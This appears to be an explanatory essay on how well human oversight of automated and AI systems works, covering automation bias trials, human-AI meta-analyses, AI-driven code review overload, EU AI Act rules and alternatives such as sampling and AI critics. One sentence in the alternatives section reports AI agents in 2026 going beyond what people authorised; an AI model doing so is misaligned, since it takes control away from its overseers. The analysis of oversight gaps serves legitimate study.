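Some household robots do chores under a remote worker's direct control. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. When a Wall Street Journal columnist tried it, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. Owners can book an employee to take over for chores the robot has not learned, and 1X can use the recordings as training data. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every current plan for humanoids in customers' homes involved a remote operator. Some household robots have learned to work in unfamiliar homes, so remote operation need not be permanent, but a company that sells household robots today has to provide people for the chores its robots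 cannot do.

### Medical systems that act without a doctor

Some medical systems work without a doctor reviewing each case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in 12 months. In the trial that led to the authorisation, the software detected 87% of people who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

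Specialists examine the people the system refers, so they can catch its false alarms. Nobody routinely reviews the people it clears, and it missed about one in eight people who had the disease. The disease can cause blindness, but it usually develops slowly, and another test a year later gives the clinic a second chance to find it.

ChestLink, software from the company Oxipit, gained European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it rates them as very likely to be normal. Radiologists read the rest. A hospital that uses it saves time on the normal X-rays but relies on the software to identify them correctly.

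In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can issue renewals in that class without prior review. A clinician still chooses the original treatment. The early reviews are meant to provide evidence that the software works before it acts alone.

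### Do low stakes explain the rest?

Many learned systems run with almost no checking because their mistakes do little harm. A spam filter hides thousands of messages that nobody reviews, and a lost newsletter rarely matters. Brooks's own company, Robust AI, has robots in warehouses and factories across North America with no remote operators. These robots fit his other explanation, because a worker can take hold of one and redirect it.

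A driverless taxi brakes for a child without human help, even though a mistake could kill the child. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo and an assistant in the US, and an answer takes seconds, so Waymo does not use remote assistance to avoid collisions. Over 127 million miles, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but a fleet that needed a person to prevent ordinary collisions would have had a terrible record over that distance.

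Developers have "boxed in" these systems, and Brooks's third law suggests that this explains the limited checking better than low stakes do. Waymo drives only in areas it has prepared for, and it stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. LumineticsCore looks for one disease in one kind of photograph. Inside such limits, developers can test a system on the situations it will usually meet, and people can leave most of its decisions unchecked even when a mistake would be serious.

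## Do human checks catch errors, and can they keep pace?

Developers cannot tightly restrict every system. A coding assistant may have to change any part of a program, and users may ask a diagnostic chatbot about any illness. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the output, which works only if that person notices the errors and has time to look for them.

### The ironies of automation

Psychologists studied this problem long before machine learning was common. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) looks at industrial plants and aircraft where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, then leave the same operators the tasks they can't automate.

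The operators also get out of practice. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After a long time watching a computer do the job, the skilled operator may perform like a beginner. But people usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which takes more skill than normal operation. They also have to act without preparation, whereas operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

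Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person asked to judge those decisions had "an impossible task".

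She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from ordinary work.

Bainbridge's "impossible task" does not arise when checking an answer is far easier than finding it, as with the logical formulas that language models learned to correct for themselves. Her points about attention and practice apply more widely. A junior programmer who only approves a model's code gets little practice at the skills needed to find mistakes in it.

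### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

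When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions and 30% of them were wrong. A real product with that error rate might soon lose its users' trust. The experiment shows that automation bias can be very large, but not how large it is in an ordinary hospital.

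Chatbot errors can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

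People defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A careful human check would be most useful for those answers.

### When people and AI do better together

These experiments planted errors, so they do not show whether people and AI do better together overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

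g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, so on average it would have been better to leave the job to that one.

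The results depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
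| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones also could not tell when the AI was wrong.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations reduced performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and seemed to improve it on creative work such as writing (g = 0.19). The improvement could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

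For a yes-or-no decision, a little arithmetic shows why checking a good system is so difficult. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly overrules a share w of the right answers. The error rate after checking is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Checking reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they introduce by overruling right ones. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches half the errors, the reviewer must wrongly overrule fewer than 12.5% of the right answers. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer still catches half the errors, that limit falls to about 0.5%. As AI improves, a reviewer who is no more careful than before may start to make results worse. Checking can still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it adds, but an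 average score doesn't show that difference in seriousness.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. People audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably contains little about models released in 2026.

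Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding. People can help by doing the parts they do best, but giving them the final say over a stronger system's answer may only make the results worse.

The same pattern appears in the trial by Goh and colleagues that Roitblat criticised for its carefully refined prompt. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The prompt may explain part of the model's lead, but doctors with access to the model still scored well below the model alone.

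### More code than people can read

The participants in these experiments had time to consider each case, but software companies increasingly produce more code than their staff can review. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

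The company got there in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, and by then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Review changed as follows:

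| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not review less in total, because 21% of 3.1 times as many pull requests is more than 39% of the original number. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold. The number of silent approvals also about tripled. Some approvers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Others may have been like Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

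The obvious measures of quality hardly moved. The company still merged most pull requests, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues give several reasons not to treat this as proof that quality held up:

- A steady merge rate says little when review has become more lenient, because weak code can pass too.
- The share of reversals can stay low simply because the total is growing so fast. The number of reversals per developer still rose.
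- Developers may have used AI for safer changes.
- Neither measure detects a fault that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out a slow decline. They also come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. For developers running fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Their habits explain part of the gap, because their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Some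 companies have deliberately abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Scientific publishing has a similar problem with invented references. An audit in The Lancet in 2026 found them in about one in 277 biomedical papers that had already been published. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in consulting, where a Deloitte report for the Australian government contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. It came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

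### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The article does not require a person to approve every output.

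These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

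Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough, since its doctors had trained in evaluating AI output and still followed bad advice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make things worse, he argued, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The evidence on automation bias supports him, but experiments on doctors cannot show whether a particular law has encouraged agencies to adopt bad systems.

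Oversight can also put the blame for a failure on a human overseer who had little real control over it, which protects the company and its technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also given her a job that required constant attention to a car that rarely needed her, the kind of job Bainbridge said people cannot do well. Federal investigators criticised the company for failing to guard against lapses in attention.

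Courts and tribunals do not always let companies shift the blame for AI errors. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight but accept much of this criticism. They agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They argue that oversight works only when an organisation assigns it deliberately, trains the overseers, and gives them enough time and information to recognise a problem and the authority to act on it. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

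They also distinguish three things an organisation might want from an overseer. The least demanding is to take over when the system reaches its limits, as a robotaxi's remote assistants do. Finding errors the system has not flagged is harder. The most demanding is for the person and system together to do better than either alone, which the average combination in both meta-analyses did not do.

This is a good answer to the claim that oversight can never work, but it leaves Green's main point intact, because an organisation would need evidence before relying on oversight. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for designing oversight, but somebody still has to test whether organisations that follow it catch more errors.

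### Alternatives to checking everything

A company that cannot check everything can check a sample. Sampling is a good way to measure how often a system fails, but it is bad at catching rare errors. If one paper in 277 has an invented reference, an editor who checks 100 papers at random has about a 70% chance of finding none. Checking 1,000 papers reduces that chance to about 3%, but the editor still won't catch invented references in papers outside the sample.

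Reviewers can do better by choosing what to check. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. A spelling correction on a help page needs less attention than a change to how customers log in.

Software can check every case when the test is simple, such as looking up references in a database. A lookup would not show whether a real paper supports the claim, so human reviewers could spend the time saved on checking that. Automatic limits on what a system may do also matter, because in 2026 AI agents at several companies went beyond what people had authorised. Software can prevent an agent from deleting a database by refusing the command, which a person reading the agent's log afterwards cannot do.

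Where no simple test exists, another model can help the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports, since they could dismiss the model's mistakes.

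Help from other models can also reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial does not show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure helped more.

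It is less clear that AI review helps developers keep up with the volume of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though many said it improved quality and speed. Perhaps the teams with the most code to review are the most likely to adopt AI review, which would hide a real benefit.

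A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a person and a model each miss 30% of errors, 9% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when they miss the same ones. Models from different companies may miss the same errors because they learned from much of the same text. A person may also check a change less carefully after seeing that an AI reviewer has approved it.
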